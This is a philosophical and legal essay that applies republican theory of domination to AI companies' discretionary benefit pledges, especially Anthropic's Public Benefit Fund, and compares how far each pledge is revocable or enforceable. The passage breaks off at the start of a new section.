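# AI benefits that depend on a company's goodwill: the republican objection

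## Why would anyone object to a promise that is kept?

In contemporary political philosophy, republicanism is a theory of freedom, unrelated to the American party. Republicans hold that people are free to the extent that nobody has power over them that they cannot check or direct. They call subjection to such power domination, and consider it wrong even if the power is never used. The republican objection to discretionary benefits applies this idea to a bargain that companies often propose, in which the public bears a risk now and the company promises to share the gains later.

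AI companies have given the bargain new importance because they impose risks on people who did not choose those risks and offer future benefits as part of the justification. Sometimes they make a dedicated pledge, such as the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. A benefit is discretionary if the provider may decide whether, when, how much or to whom to give. A secured entitlement is a benefit that its holder can claim and have enforced, and that the provider cannot withdraw at will.

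On the discounting view, a discretionary benefit counts towards justifying the risk at its value multiplied by the probability that the company will keep its pledge. On the republican view, dependence on the company's goodwill is itself a wrong to the people who bear the risk, so a benefit that the company can withdraw at will cannot help to justify what the company does to them. Defenders of both views object to broken promises, but only defenders of the republican view still object when the company keeps its promise.

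Suppose a factory owner exposes each resident near her plant to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss valued at $1,000,000, without asking them first. She promises to pay each of them $2,000, but no contract or statute obliges her to, and she can cut, delay or cancel the payment without penalty. The figures are illustrative, and the payment is set at twice the average loss of $1,000 per resident so that its size is not the obvious objection. If she pays everybody in full and on time, someone who holds the discounting view will struggle to say what a contract would have added. Republicans think it would have added something, and their argument starts with slavery.

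### The kindly master

The modern theory is largely the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relation that made a slave dependent on the will of a master, the *dominus*. They contrasted the slave with the free person, who could choose within a standard range of matters regardless of what anyone else wished. The slave's condition was the same however much latitude the master allowed.

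The kindly master is the standard example that grew out of this. He never interferes with his slaves, though he could whenever he liked. Republicans use him against a rival account of freedom, made famous by Isaiah Berlin in the twentieth century, on which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out the awkward consequences of that account. The kindly master's slaves enjoy a good measure of freedom, and more of it than an abusive master's slaves. A slave who studies his master's moods also becomes freer as he gets better at pleasing him. A follower of Berlin can accept all this and add that slavery is bad for other reasons. But the last consequence is hard to accept. The slave is plainly better off for his insight, but it is odd to call the improvement a gain in freedom when he has won it by making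 himself agreeable to his owner.

Berlin rejected the idea that people are free whenever nothing blocks what they want to do, because a prisoner could then free himself by coming to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including the doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts this image and adds a doorkeeper who leaves all the doors open but could shut any of them at will. People then go through only with the doorkeeper's permission, so Pettit holds that freedom also requires that there be no doorkeeper.

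The same pattern holds for whole peoples. A colony may win independence from an empire that mostly neglected it, then acquire a government that passes far more laws than the empire did. If we measure freedom only by counting interferences, independence made the colonists less free. Joseph Priestley made the republican point in 1769, when he wrote that a power able to compel the lightly governed American colonists to pay one penny could also compel them to pay "the last penny they have".

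Pettit's modern parallels are less extreme. A husband may have powers, by law or custom, that his wife lacks. An employer who can dismiss staff at will may let them say what they like at election time, but they are then speaking with the employer's permission.

None of these people has promised anything, but republicans think a promise would change little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) notes that nobody stops objecting to slave owners and tyrants on hearing that they will use their powers gently, and that emancipation requires them to lose those powers. Many republicans go further and deny that self-regulation by the powerful can reduce domination. Pettit has held that only external checks reduce it, except for inner obstacles as disabling as a deep neurosis. The plant owner's honesty, her intention to pay and her habit of keeping her word are to her credit,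 but none of them would stop her if she changed her mind.

### Pettit's definition of domination

Pettit's best-known definition of domination dates from 1996. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), which applies republican theory to artificial intelligence, quotes it as the clearest statement of the idea. By this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The capacity is enough, so even a kindly master dominates. Someone who would go to jail for interfering does not, because they couldn't interfere with impunity.

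Pettit has since defined interference more exactly. In the 2026 paper, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Replacement matters most here because it covers risk. On Pettit's account, someone who raises the probability that an option will bring a loss the chooser cares about has replaced that option. By that standard, the plant owner has already changed what her neighbours can choose, because the option of living in the area now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a heavy loss. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm have examined this kind of case in their work on risk and domination.

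Domination comes in degrees, and Pettit's 2024 chapter lists what can vary: how agreeable the powerful party finds interfering, whether its power rests on a lucky opportunity or a lasting asymmetry, whether it ever uses that power, how much the interference would damage the option, and how many obstacles it would face. A mugger has a momentary advantage over a passer-by, while a corporation may have a lasting one over the community around it. Pettit lists that relation with those of employers to workers and lenders to debtors.

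Only some instances of such power are grounds for serious complaint. Pettit is concerned with the domination of persons, which occurs when the power reaches into their basic liberties. These are the choices people need to live a normal life in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house or changing jobs. By his eyeball test, people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. People can pass this test without total security, and sometimes without legal protection. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of losing other people's esteem, may clearly be enough to keep the rich from using some of their powers.

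This concession matters a good deal for pledges. If the whole town would shun the plant owner for breaking her word, and she could not bear that, she faces a kind of external check, and her promise is less discretionary than it appears. But the check is only as strong as her dependence on the town's opinion, so it would not constrain an owner who lives elsewhere or who would lose little by being unpopular.

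### When is power arbitrary?

Older republican texts object to "arbitrary" power, and philosophers have argued at length about what the word should mean. It cannot mean random or unpredictable, because then a slave who learned to predict his master would no longer be dominated. "Discretionary" comes closer, though some discretion is harmless. The United States Congress leaves many decisions to the Federal Reserve, and on the republican view this makes nobody less free as long as the bank remains answerable for pursuing known goals by permitted means.

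Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, compare three readings of the term and attribute to Frank Lovett the one on which power is arbitrary insofar as it is unconstrained. Lovett defends his conception in *What counts as arbitrary power?*. For him, power stops being arbitrary once effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. He imagines a dominant group that agrees to have its privileges written down and impartially enforced by independent judges. The rules still favour the group, but others are no longer subject to its whims, and Lovett counts this as a reduction in domination. He was once willing to say that even apartheid might cease to dominate in a possible world where officials strictly followed explicit rules, although it would remain oppressive.

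In his recent work, Pettit instead treats power as arbitrary insofar as the people subject to it do not control it. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he does not dominate her, because he does so on her terms. Rules alone would not satisfy Pettit if the people living under them had no share in directing them.

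Arnold and Harris themselves defend a reading on which power is arbitrary to the extent that nothing forces it to track the interests of those subject to it. They find this view in Pettit's early writing and think he was right the first time. Whether he ever held it is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism denies that Pettit ever defined arbitrary power as unjust or illegitimate, though it grants that some early passages may have suggested this. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "interests". The early Pettit measured interests by what people avow or are ready to avow, and power that must follow people's avowed interests is fairly close to power that they control.

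Each reading faces an objection. Arnold and Harris point out that a rule to expel minority students is also a constraint, so Lovett would have to say that it removes domination. Against Pettit, they ask what happens if the neighbour who holds the key to the cupboard stops valuing the friendship. If control depends on the neighbour's goodwill, it looks like the dependence it was meant to replace. Their own reading is open to Lovett's complaint that a theory of domination built on people's true interests becomes a theory of the common good and leaves no separate place for a worry about power.

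The owner of the plant as first described has uncontrolled power on all three readings. No rule binds her, the residents have no hold over her, and although her payment serves their interests, nothing forces it to. The readings differ on what would remedy this. An ordinance that fixed the payment, with a court to enforce it, would satisfy Lovett whether the sum was $2,000 or $20, even if the residents had no part in writing it. Arnold and Harris would want some guarantee that the sum answered to the residents' interests, which a regulator under a suitable statute might provide. Pettit would ask whether the residents had any share in controlling the terms. From here on, "uncontrolled power" is used in Pettit's sense. Companies will usually find his standard the hardest to meet, because they can publish rules for themselves and submit to an auditor without giving the public any say.

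### What dependence does to people

Republicans argue that living under uncontrolled power causes several harms, chiefly insecurity, ingratiation and lost standing. A reliably kept promise reduces some of these harms more than others.

Keeping the promise weakens the objection about insecurity more than it weakens the others. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on race, gender and domination, repeats a traditional explanation of why slaves with benevolent masters are unfree, that people in servitude live "in a state of permanent uncertainty" even if nobody interferes with them. A resident who cannot be sure of the $2,000 has a similar difficulty on a small scale, since she cannot borrow against the money or rely on it in deciding to stay. But the uncertainty shrinks as the owner proves reliable. People who hold the discounting view can also account for it easily, because they already value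 the promise less when it is in doubt and can lower its value again for the worry that the doubt causes.

Ingratiation is different, since it can be what keeps the benefit coming. Hamilton borrows Pettit's example of a spouse who heaps praise on a belligerent partner to head off his temper, which may work perfectly. Residents who hope for a payment may likewise say nothing about the smoke and cheer when the owner opens a new wing. Outside observers would see a promise kept and a contented town. Victoria Costa has used such behaviour to defend the republican definition of domination. If only actual or attempted interference counted as domination, she argues, women who escape interference by seduction, ingratiation or avoidance would not be dominated, and that seems wrong. Still, some arrangements give nobody a reason to flatter. An owner who pays by automatic transfer and takes no interest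 in local opinion may not respond to praise or complaint.

Even then, a difference in standing remains. Pettit has written of the dominated as people who lack "standing among persons" and who do not count as "a voice worth hearing". A resident with a claim can demand the money and protest if it is late, while one who merely expects it can only ask. This difference does not depend on anyone's feelings, since Pettit holds that people who learn only afterwards that they were in someone's power were not fully free at the time. So if a promise that the owner certainly keeps still leaves something wrong, the loss of standing must be most of what is wrong. The example of the slave cannot show how serious that loss is when every resident receives the full $2,000, because slaves lack standing in nearly everything they do and the residents lack it in one transaction.

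### Objections to the kindly master

William Paley, in 1785, was perhaps the first to suspect that "domination" is an obscure name for something simpler, a lack of security against interference. Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others, have since pressed the same point. In a hypothetical example, two towns have identical plants, and the chance of payment is 99 per cent in both. Payment depends on the owner's generous temperament in the first town and on a court in the second. If security is what matters, the residents of both towns are equally well placed. The discounting view gives the same result.

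Republicans reply that a person with a very benevolent master still has a master. In support, Pettit now distinguishes two situations. In one, it is *possible that* somebody will one day acquire the power to interfere with a person. In the other, somebody already has that power, and it is *possible for* them to use it. Pettit grants that the risk of interference is a reason for concern in both situations, and that people will worry more as it rises. He calls this concern probability-based. But a person already in another's power also has a power-based concern, which remains however unlikely interference becomes.

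This is about as close as the literature comes to stating the disagreement between the republican and discounting views. The distinction establishes that power and probability are different, so republicans are not simply confused about risk, but it does not establish that power matters once the probability is fixed. That claim still rests on the reaction to the kindly master, and the distinction gives no further reason for unease to a reader whose only worry is that he may turn nasty.

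Other critics think that Pettit's definition covers too many people. A gentle giant could overpower his neighbours, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. If the bare capacity to interfere is enough, both dominate the people around them, and domination becomes too ordinary to complain about. Marilyn Friedman would reserve the word for actual or attempted arbitrary interference, which would exclude the kindly master as well as the nurse. Defenders of the republican view prefer to narrow the idea of capacity to what a person can do without risk of sanction from others. This excludes the giant and the nurse, who would face prosecution, but not the plant owner, who would face no sanction for cancelling the payment.

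Niko Kolodny's criticism, the main subject of Pettit's 2026 paper, could do more damage in the case of companies. Kolodny believes that slavery and caste are wrong fundamentally because they set one person beneath another, a condition he calls subordination. He adds that subordination can hold only between natural persons, because it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. He also thinks that inequalities of power matter less when people can readily escape them or when they are limited in scope. If Kolodny is right, the residents might have a complaint against an owner who lives up the hill, but hardly against a corporation, and critics of AI companies would have to redirect their complaint to the people in charge. Pettit answers that power over others is what makes someone a master, that inferior rank usually results from such power, and that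 a collective able to form plans and act on them can hold such power as well as an individual can. On the narrow question of companies, Pettit seems to have the stronger argument. People who depend on an insurer's discretion have an intelligible grievance against the insurer, whether or not they feel inferior to anyone who works there.

### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in place, the republican objection to discretionary benefits runs as follows.

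1. The promisor keeps uncontrolled power over the exposed, that is, over the people on whom its activity imposes a risk.
2. Such power dominates the exposed even if the promisor keeps the promise.
3. A benefit that people hold on those terms cannot help to justify the risk.
4. So only secured entitlements can help to justify it.

This argument is reconstructed from several authors who were mostly writing about other things. The second premise has the clearest origin, since it is the lesson of the kindly master and Pettit has defended it for three decades. It also explains why anyone would object to a promise that is kept.

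The third premise has much less support. The closest republican idea is a suspicion of charity. In the 2024 chapter Pettit warns that people who are homeless, hungry or in urgent need of medical care might have to depend on "the philanthropic or exploitative offers of others", and that this exposes them to domination. His warning covers philanthropists as well as exploiters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism has a similar remark about people who depend on the whims of voluntary charity. But the conclusion in both places is that the public should provide for basic needs, and neither remark is about justifying risk. Even if a gift leaves its recipient dependent, it does not follow that the gift counts for nothing in the giver's favour. The residents can spend the $2,000 whatever its origin. To get from "this benefit comes with domination" to "this benefit cannot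 justify the risk", the objection needs a further principle about justification, and republican theory does not obviously contain one.

The fourth premise is really a conclusion from the other three, and it follows only if every benefit is either discretionary or secured. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a trust that the promisor could revoke only with difficulty, or a public commitment that it would suffer badly for breaking. Pettit accepts that norms and esteem can sometimes protect people well enough, so a republican has no reason to insist on a right enforceable in court. The "only" in the fourth premise is easiest to defend if "secured" covers any external check that the promisor cannot ignore.

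That leaves the first premise, which involves two separate powers. The plant owner decides how much risk the residents bear and whether they receive the money. Her power over the risk clearly fits Pettit's definition, because she can worsen her neighbours' options at will. Her power over the money is harder to classify, since a resident who never receives a gift has the same options as before the promise. Hamilton's study applies republican theory to AI companies, but it is about the influence that advertising and social media algorithms, and the firms behind them, have over users. How a company treats its users doesn't determine whether it has bound itself to pay what it promised. Whether the first premise is true of a given pledge therefore depends on the pledge's own terms: who may amend it, who may enforce it, and what the promisor would lose by abandoning it.

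## What do AI companies' pledges leave to the companies to decide?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 per cent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. Anthropic suggests the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". Its main example of a problem for the fund is AI's effect on the labour market. The company has already committed $200 million to this problem and thinks bolder measures may be needed.

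The announcement left many terms open. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic had not disclosed who would govern the fund, who would be eligible for its money or when it would pay. It also had not disclosed the baseline, the method for calculating the milestones or whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling. Anthropic promised more detail on governance and thresholds in the following months, and a report on its progress towards its mission, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, a Reuters story.

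### Where the shares are now

On 26 October Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement an American company makes public before it first sells shares on an exchange. It filed a third amendment on 17 November and priced the shares at $83 the next day. Canelakes (2026) writes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, a report for *Fortune*, that the S-1 shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares to the fund. That was 5 per cent of the company's fully diluted shares on 30 June, a count that includes shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, the stake was worth about $74 billion.

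If Anthropic has already contributed the shares, its stockholders have presumably approved, so the one condition that let anyone outside the board block the 5 per cent no longer matters. But after the listing, the Associated Press still wrote in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL, that the company "plans to dedicate" the shares. The two reports may differ only in emphasis, because a fund can hold shares for years before it pays anyone. Canelakes found that Anthropic had announced no timetable for distributions as of 23 November.

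The further 2 per cent is less certain. The technology site TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first threshold at $124.50, about 42 per cent above the price on 23 November. Later thresholds depend on how Anthropic calculates them. At a share price of $830, ten times the baseline, the fund could grow to 15 per cent of the company if each threshold is 50 per cent above the one before, because the price would have passed five thresholds. If each threshold instead adds half of the original baseline, the price would have passed eighteen, and the fund could grow to 41 per cent. Both figures ignore dilution from new shares. Under either method, the board may decide to add nothing.

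Some of the uncertainty about the fund comes from the share price rather than from Anthropic's discretion. TechCrunch put Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion on the first day of trading, counting the fund, the shares that employees had pledged and the company's match on those shares. Canelakes repeated the calculation two trading days later and got $144 billion, because the share price had fallen. A fund with the strictest rules holding the same stock would also have lost value.

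### What an LLC can do that a foundation cannot

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company, or LLC, and owns all of it. An LLC is an ordinary business entity whose owners write most of its rules in a private agreement. Anthropic says it chose this form over a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities, because it wanted "adjustability between different forms of giving".

A charity funded by one company would normally count as a private foundation under American tax law. In 1969 Congress imposed strict rules on private foundations, partly because donors were taking tax deductions for gifts to foundations that then paid out very little. The best-known rule requires most private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent of the value of their investments each year (a figure unrelated to the 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares). A foundation that falls short owes a penalty tax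 on the shortfall, and a much heavier one if it still doesn't distribute the money. A foundation with a $74 billion stake would have to spend roughly $3.7 billion a year on grants and related expenses, while the LLC has no required minimum.

Private foundations face other restrictions. They generally may not do business with their major donors, even on fair terms. They may not spend money on political campaigns, and they can do very little lobbying. They must publish their grants every year. Most importantly for the republican argument, they must keep their assets in charitable use permanently. A donor who regrets the gift cannot take it back, and a state attorney general can go to court if the foundation puts the assets to other uses.

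Anthropic has respectable reasons for avoiding some of these rules. A foundation's payments to individuals must serve a charitable purpose, such as relieving poverty, which might exclude workers whom AI had made worse off but not poor. The limits on a foundation's holdings in a donor's business might also force it to sell much of its Anthropic stock within a few years. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan also cited flexibility when they chose an LLC for their philanthropy in 2015. A company generally gets no charitable deduction for moving shares into an LLC it owns until the money reaches a charity. A defender of the fund can therefore say that taxpayers haven't yet subsidised it and have less claim to set its terms.

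But the LLC that lets Anthropic give in unusual ways also lets it decide not to give. Anthropic owns the LLC, so the contribution moved shares to an entity that the company controls, and nobody outside has received anything yet. The sole owner of an LLC can ordinarily rewrite its agreement, replace its managers, or dissolve it and take back the assets. Anthropic could give up these powers by writing an agreement that it cannot change without an independent body's consent, and it may do so when it publishes the fund's governance. Without such a restriction, it can probably reverse the contribution.

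In the plant example, this would be like the factory owner moving the residents' money into a separate bank account in her own name. The step has some value, because it suggests that she means to pay and the residents would notice if the account were suddenly empty. But she is still the only one who can withdraw the money.

Anthropic has announced that the LLC will not use its Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving. This limit covers only the equity in the fund. The company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and can make more such donations from its other money. Anthropic also set the limit itself and can lift it unless the LLC's agreement provides otherwise.

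### Who decides inside Anthropic

"Anthropic decides" is a simplification, because the company divides power in an unusual way. By default, a parent company's board controls its wholly owned LLC. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general stockholder vote elects the other three. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of that vote through a single special share, which they own through their own LLC.

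The trust makes the pledge less dependent on the founders' goodwill. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. If the founders wanted to keep the shares and the four directors elected by the trust disagreed, the founders would lose the vote. The trust's independence is harder to judge. The trustees choose their own successors, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

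None of these arrangements gives power to the people exposed to the companies' decisions. A worker who loses her job to AI cannot vote for the trustees. She can buy ordinary shares, but together these carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so the founders can outvote all the public stockholders combined. On Lovett's view, it matters whether effective rules constrain the board. Pettit would also ask what part the public has in directing the board, and under the present terms it has none.

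Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, its stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Those people would include most of the exposed, but they cannot enforce the duty. Directors owe them no duty on account of their interests, and only stockholders can sue over the balancing. In a listed company, the stockholders suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price on 23 November, that meant about 22,800 shares. Even a stockholder who qualified would have to show that the directors had failed to balance the interests, which is much harder than showing that a fund had not paid.

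Before the listing, legal scholars and policy experts raised similar doubts in an Associated Press story, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. They said that Anthropic's governance leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The same story also reports the case for becoming a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, recalls that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because of their duties to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other things. This is a good reason to adopt the form, but the added discretion mostly helps a board that already wants to be generous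 and faces stockholders who object. It does much less to change what a reluctant board does.

### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth or, in some reports, of their equity in the company. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, more than the fund. The pledge is also easier to withdraw. Canelakes quotes the S-1, where Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

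The founders cannot give most of their shares away immediately because they have agreed to a lockup, which restricts early holders from selling for up to a year from 18 November. The lockup may end sooner, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and the founders can dispose of some shares after about 180 days. A delay caused by the lockup is therefore not a sign of bad faith. The Associated Press reported that at least one co-founder planned to make donations within weeks of the listing.

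A founder who changed his mind would be hard to sue. American courts generally don't enforce promises to make gifts. They make exceptions when somebody has reasonably relied on the promise, and some courts are more willing to enforce pledges to charities. But a claimant must usually show that the donor made the promise to her in particular. The founders have named no recipients, so a charity can't easily claim that a founder broke a promise to it. The phrase in the S-1 also weakens any complaint from investors or charities that they took the pledge for a firm obligation.

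Anthropic has less discretion over its promise to match shares that employees pledge to charity. Under a plan filed with the S-1, it gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw matches of about $53 billion. Depending on the plan's wording, an employee who has met its conditions may have a contractual right to the match. If so, this is the closest that Anthropic's large commitments come to a secured entitlement, although it belongs to employees and not to the exposed public.

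Even an irrevocable gift may take a long time to reach anyone. Some employees use donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts from which donors recommend grants after giving up ownership of the money. The law sets no annual minimum for these grants. In November Anthropic promised $50 million to one of these accounts, held at the San Francisco Foundation, to support nonprofits in the Bay Area until the end of 2027. A food bank, a toy programme and two other local organisations shared the first $500,000. The pledge is less than a thousandth of the value of the Public Benefit Fund, but it has a sum, an end date and a named recipient, so it would be much easier to tell whether Anthropic had kept it.

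### The OpenAI Foundation and Elon Musk

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, said in March 2026 that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, in areas such as curing diseases, the economic effects of AI and protection against AI's risks. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company. The stake was then worth around $130 billion, so $1 billion was less than 1 per cent of its value.

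The foundation's board decides how much to give, when and to whom, and most of its directors also sat on the company's board when it restructured. The foundation has much the same discretion over its giving as Anthropic, but as a charity, it must use its assets for charitable purposes, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take it to court if it diverts them. It can miss the $1 billion target or choose new causes, but it can't simply hand the stake back to OpenAI's investors. Elected officials therefore have a power over the foundation that they lack over Anthropic's LLC, although no patient or displaced worker can demand a grant from the foundation.

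Musk runs xAI, a competitor of both companies. He responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public", and has said that he will do so. A direct gift has an advantage over a fund, because people who own shares can keep or sell them without asking the donor. Until they receive the shares, the benefit remains at Musk's discretion, because he decides how many to give, when to give them and who counts as the public. By contrast, OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would need a government to act.

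The table compares these pledges. Its last two columns are based mostly on general rules of American law, which a pledge's detailed terms could change.

| Pledge | Who decides the amount? | Who decides the timing? | Who decides the recipients? | Who can revoke it? | Who could sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund: first 5% | 846.8 million shares contributed; Anthropic decides how much to pay out | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, as sole owner of the LLC | Stockholders with a large enough holding, over the duty to balance interests |
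| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund: further 2% steps | Anthropic's board, which may add nothing | The board, once the company's value passes a threshold | Anthropic | The board can decline each step | Probably nobody over a refusal alone |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | Each founder | Each founder, subject to the lockup | Each founder | Each founder | Probably nobody, until a founder makes a binding promise to a recipient |
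| OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion | The foundation's board | The board; the stated period is a year | The board, within its charitable purposes | The board can change its plans but must keep the assets in charitable use | State attorneys general, over misuse of charitable assets |
| Musk's shares for the public | Musk | Musk | Musk, who has to settle who counts as the public | Musk, until he transfers the shares | Probably nobody on the statement alone |

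### How people received the pledges

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty has influenced many donors in the technology industry, called the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. He was speaking of the charitable money around Anthropic in general, not the fund's legal terms. His enthusiasm is understandable, since $74 billion could do a great deal of good whoever owns the LLC. Some nonprofits are preparing to expand, though they aren't counting on an immediate windfall.

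Others questioned how much of the money would arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks this generation of donors may move faster, because they believe that AI brings both extreme danger and great promise. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, said that large sums are hard to spend well. Someone who holds the discounting view can share these doubts about whether and when the donors will pay. Musk's reply comes closer to the republican complaint, because it concerns who should hold the shares.

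### What Anthropic tells investors about the risk

Anthropic has also stated publicly that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Reuters story on the fund mentions this warning alongside the prospectus, which devotes roughly 80 of the 261 pages of its main body to risk factors. The page count is a poor guide to how seriously the company takes catastrophe, because risk factors in a prospectus cover anything that might hurt the investment, including competitors and the cost of computing power. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to look like a normal company.

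On his reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the development of its most capable models only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic can argue that a company that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. That argument shows that Anthropic does not control the total risk from AI, but the company still decides how much risk its own work adds, which is the same power the plant owner has over her neighbours.

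Anthropic presents the fund as a new way to pursue its mission, not as payment for this risk, and the example it gives is lost work, not lost lives. Anyone who cites the fund as part of a justification for the danger is therefore making an argument on the company's behalf. It would also be hard to weigh the payment against the risk. Each resident near the plant faces a known chance of loss and expects a known payment, whereas Anthropic has promised nothing to any particular person, and $74 billion divided among eight billion people would be about $9 each.

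Investors are in a stronger position than other people exposed to the risks. American securities law lets buyers of newly issued shares sue if the prospectus misleads them about something important, which is one reason companies list so many risks. Investors can also read the warnings and decide not to buy. People who own no shares face the same catastrophic risk but cannot avoid it by staying out of the market, and under the fund's present terms they would have no claim if it never paid them anything.

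## Can withholding a benefit be a form of domination?

The public has no claim on Anthropic's fund, just as nobody has a claim to a bequest from a stranger. A stranger who is thinking of leaving a man $2,000 in her will can change her mind for any reason or none, and it would be odd to say that she dominates him in the meantime. Republicans who want to criticise the plant owner for making the residents' $2,000 depend on her discretion have to explain how she differs from the stranger.

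Pettit defines domination as a power to interfere, which makes it hard to count withholding a benefit as domination. Someone who decides against making a gift does not seem to interfere, since the person who might have received it can still do everything he could do before. A critic can therefore agree with republicans about slavery but reject their objection to discretionary benefits, because even a kindly master could take away what his slaves have, while a donor can only fail to add to what people have.

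Republicans count some refusals as interference. Pettit's example, quoted in *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, is a pharmacist who "without good reason refuses to sell an urgently required medicine". Another, from the same article, is a supplier who exploits a monopoly to raise the price of a medicine enormously. But the article does not extend the point to hospital staff who decide which patients get extra sessions of psychotherapy, or to relatives who decide how often to drive someone with mobility problems. These people have what it calls "assistive arbitrary power". They can withhold help at will, but doing so would not ordinarily be interference.

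The pharmacist's customer urgently needs medicine and had good reason to think he could buy it in a pharmacy. Her refusal takes that option from him. Whether a refusal takes something away therefore depends on what we compare it with. Suppose the plant's owner cancels the payment she promised. The residents are each $2,000 worse off than if she had paid. They are no worse off than on the day before she made the promise, when the plant was already running. But they are $1,000 worse off on average than before the plant opened, because they bear the risk and get nothing for it. Anyone who says that the owner merely fails to give has assumed that the day before the promise is the right comparison.

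Republicans can answer in at least four ways. They can appeal to people's reliance on the money, to what people would lose by leaving, to the owner's control of the risk, or to the idea that some goods have to be dependable. A case between the stranger and the plant owner will help to test these answers. A woman's employer pays her a $10,000 bonus every December. The bonus is discretionary under her contract, but she has received it six years running, and she and her husband have taken out a larger mortgage, relying on it.

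### When people have relied on the money

A promise, or even a habit of paying, can change what people stand to lose. Once the couple have signed the mortgage, they can't go back to living as if they had never expected a bonus. They could keep the house in November, but if the employer stops paying in December, they may not be able to in January. That looks like the removal of an option, which Pettit would call interference. Jaarte, in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, follows the philosopher G. A. Cohen in suggesting that people's self-respect can also suffer when they fall below the standard of living they are used to.

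Lawyers can measure such losses using a distinction that Lon Fuller and William Perdue drew in 1936, between a person's interest in getting what she was promised and her interest in being no worse off than if nobody had promised her anything. The two amounts can differ greatly. A resident who hears about the $2,000 and spends $600 on something she would otherwise have gone without has lost at most $600 by relying on the owner. Her neighbour, who spent nothing, has lost only the hope of receiving the money. So reliance turns part of a withheld benefit into a real loss, but only for people who acted on the promise.

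It also gives republicans an awkward result. An employer can state clearly that the bonus may stop at any time, and a company can call its founders' pledges voluntary and revocable, as Anthropic did. After such a warning, people have less reason to count on the money and a weaker complaint if it never comes. That may be the right way to decide who owes compensation, but it seems wrong as a test of domination, because the warning does not reduce the promisor's power over the money.

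A republican might reply that the warning does some good, since people who don't count on a benefit are less in the provider's power. But some people have to count on it. If the couple needed the bonus to afford a home near her work, they may have read the contract carefully and signed the mortgage anyway.

### Dependence and the cost of leaving

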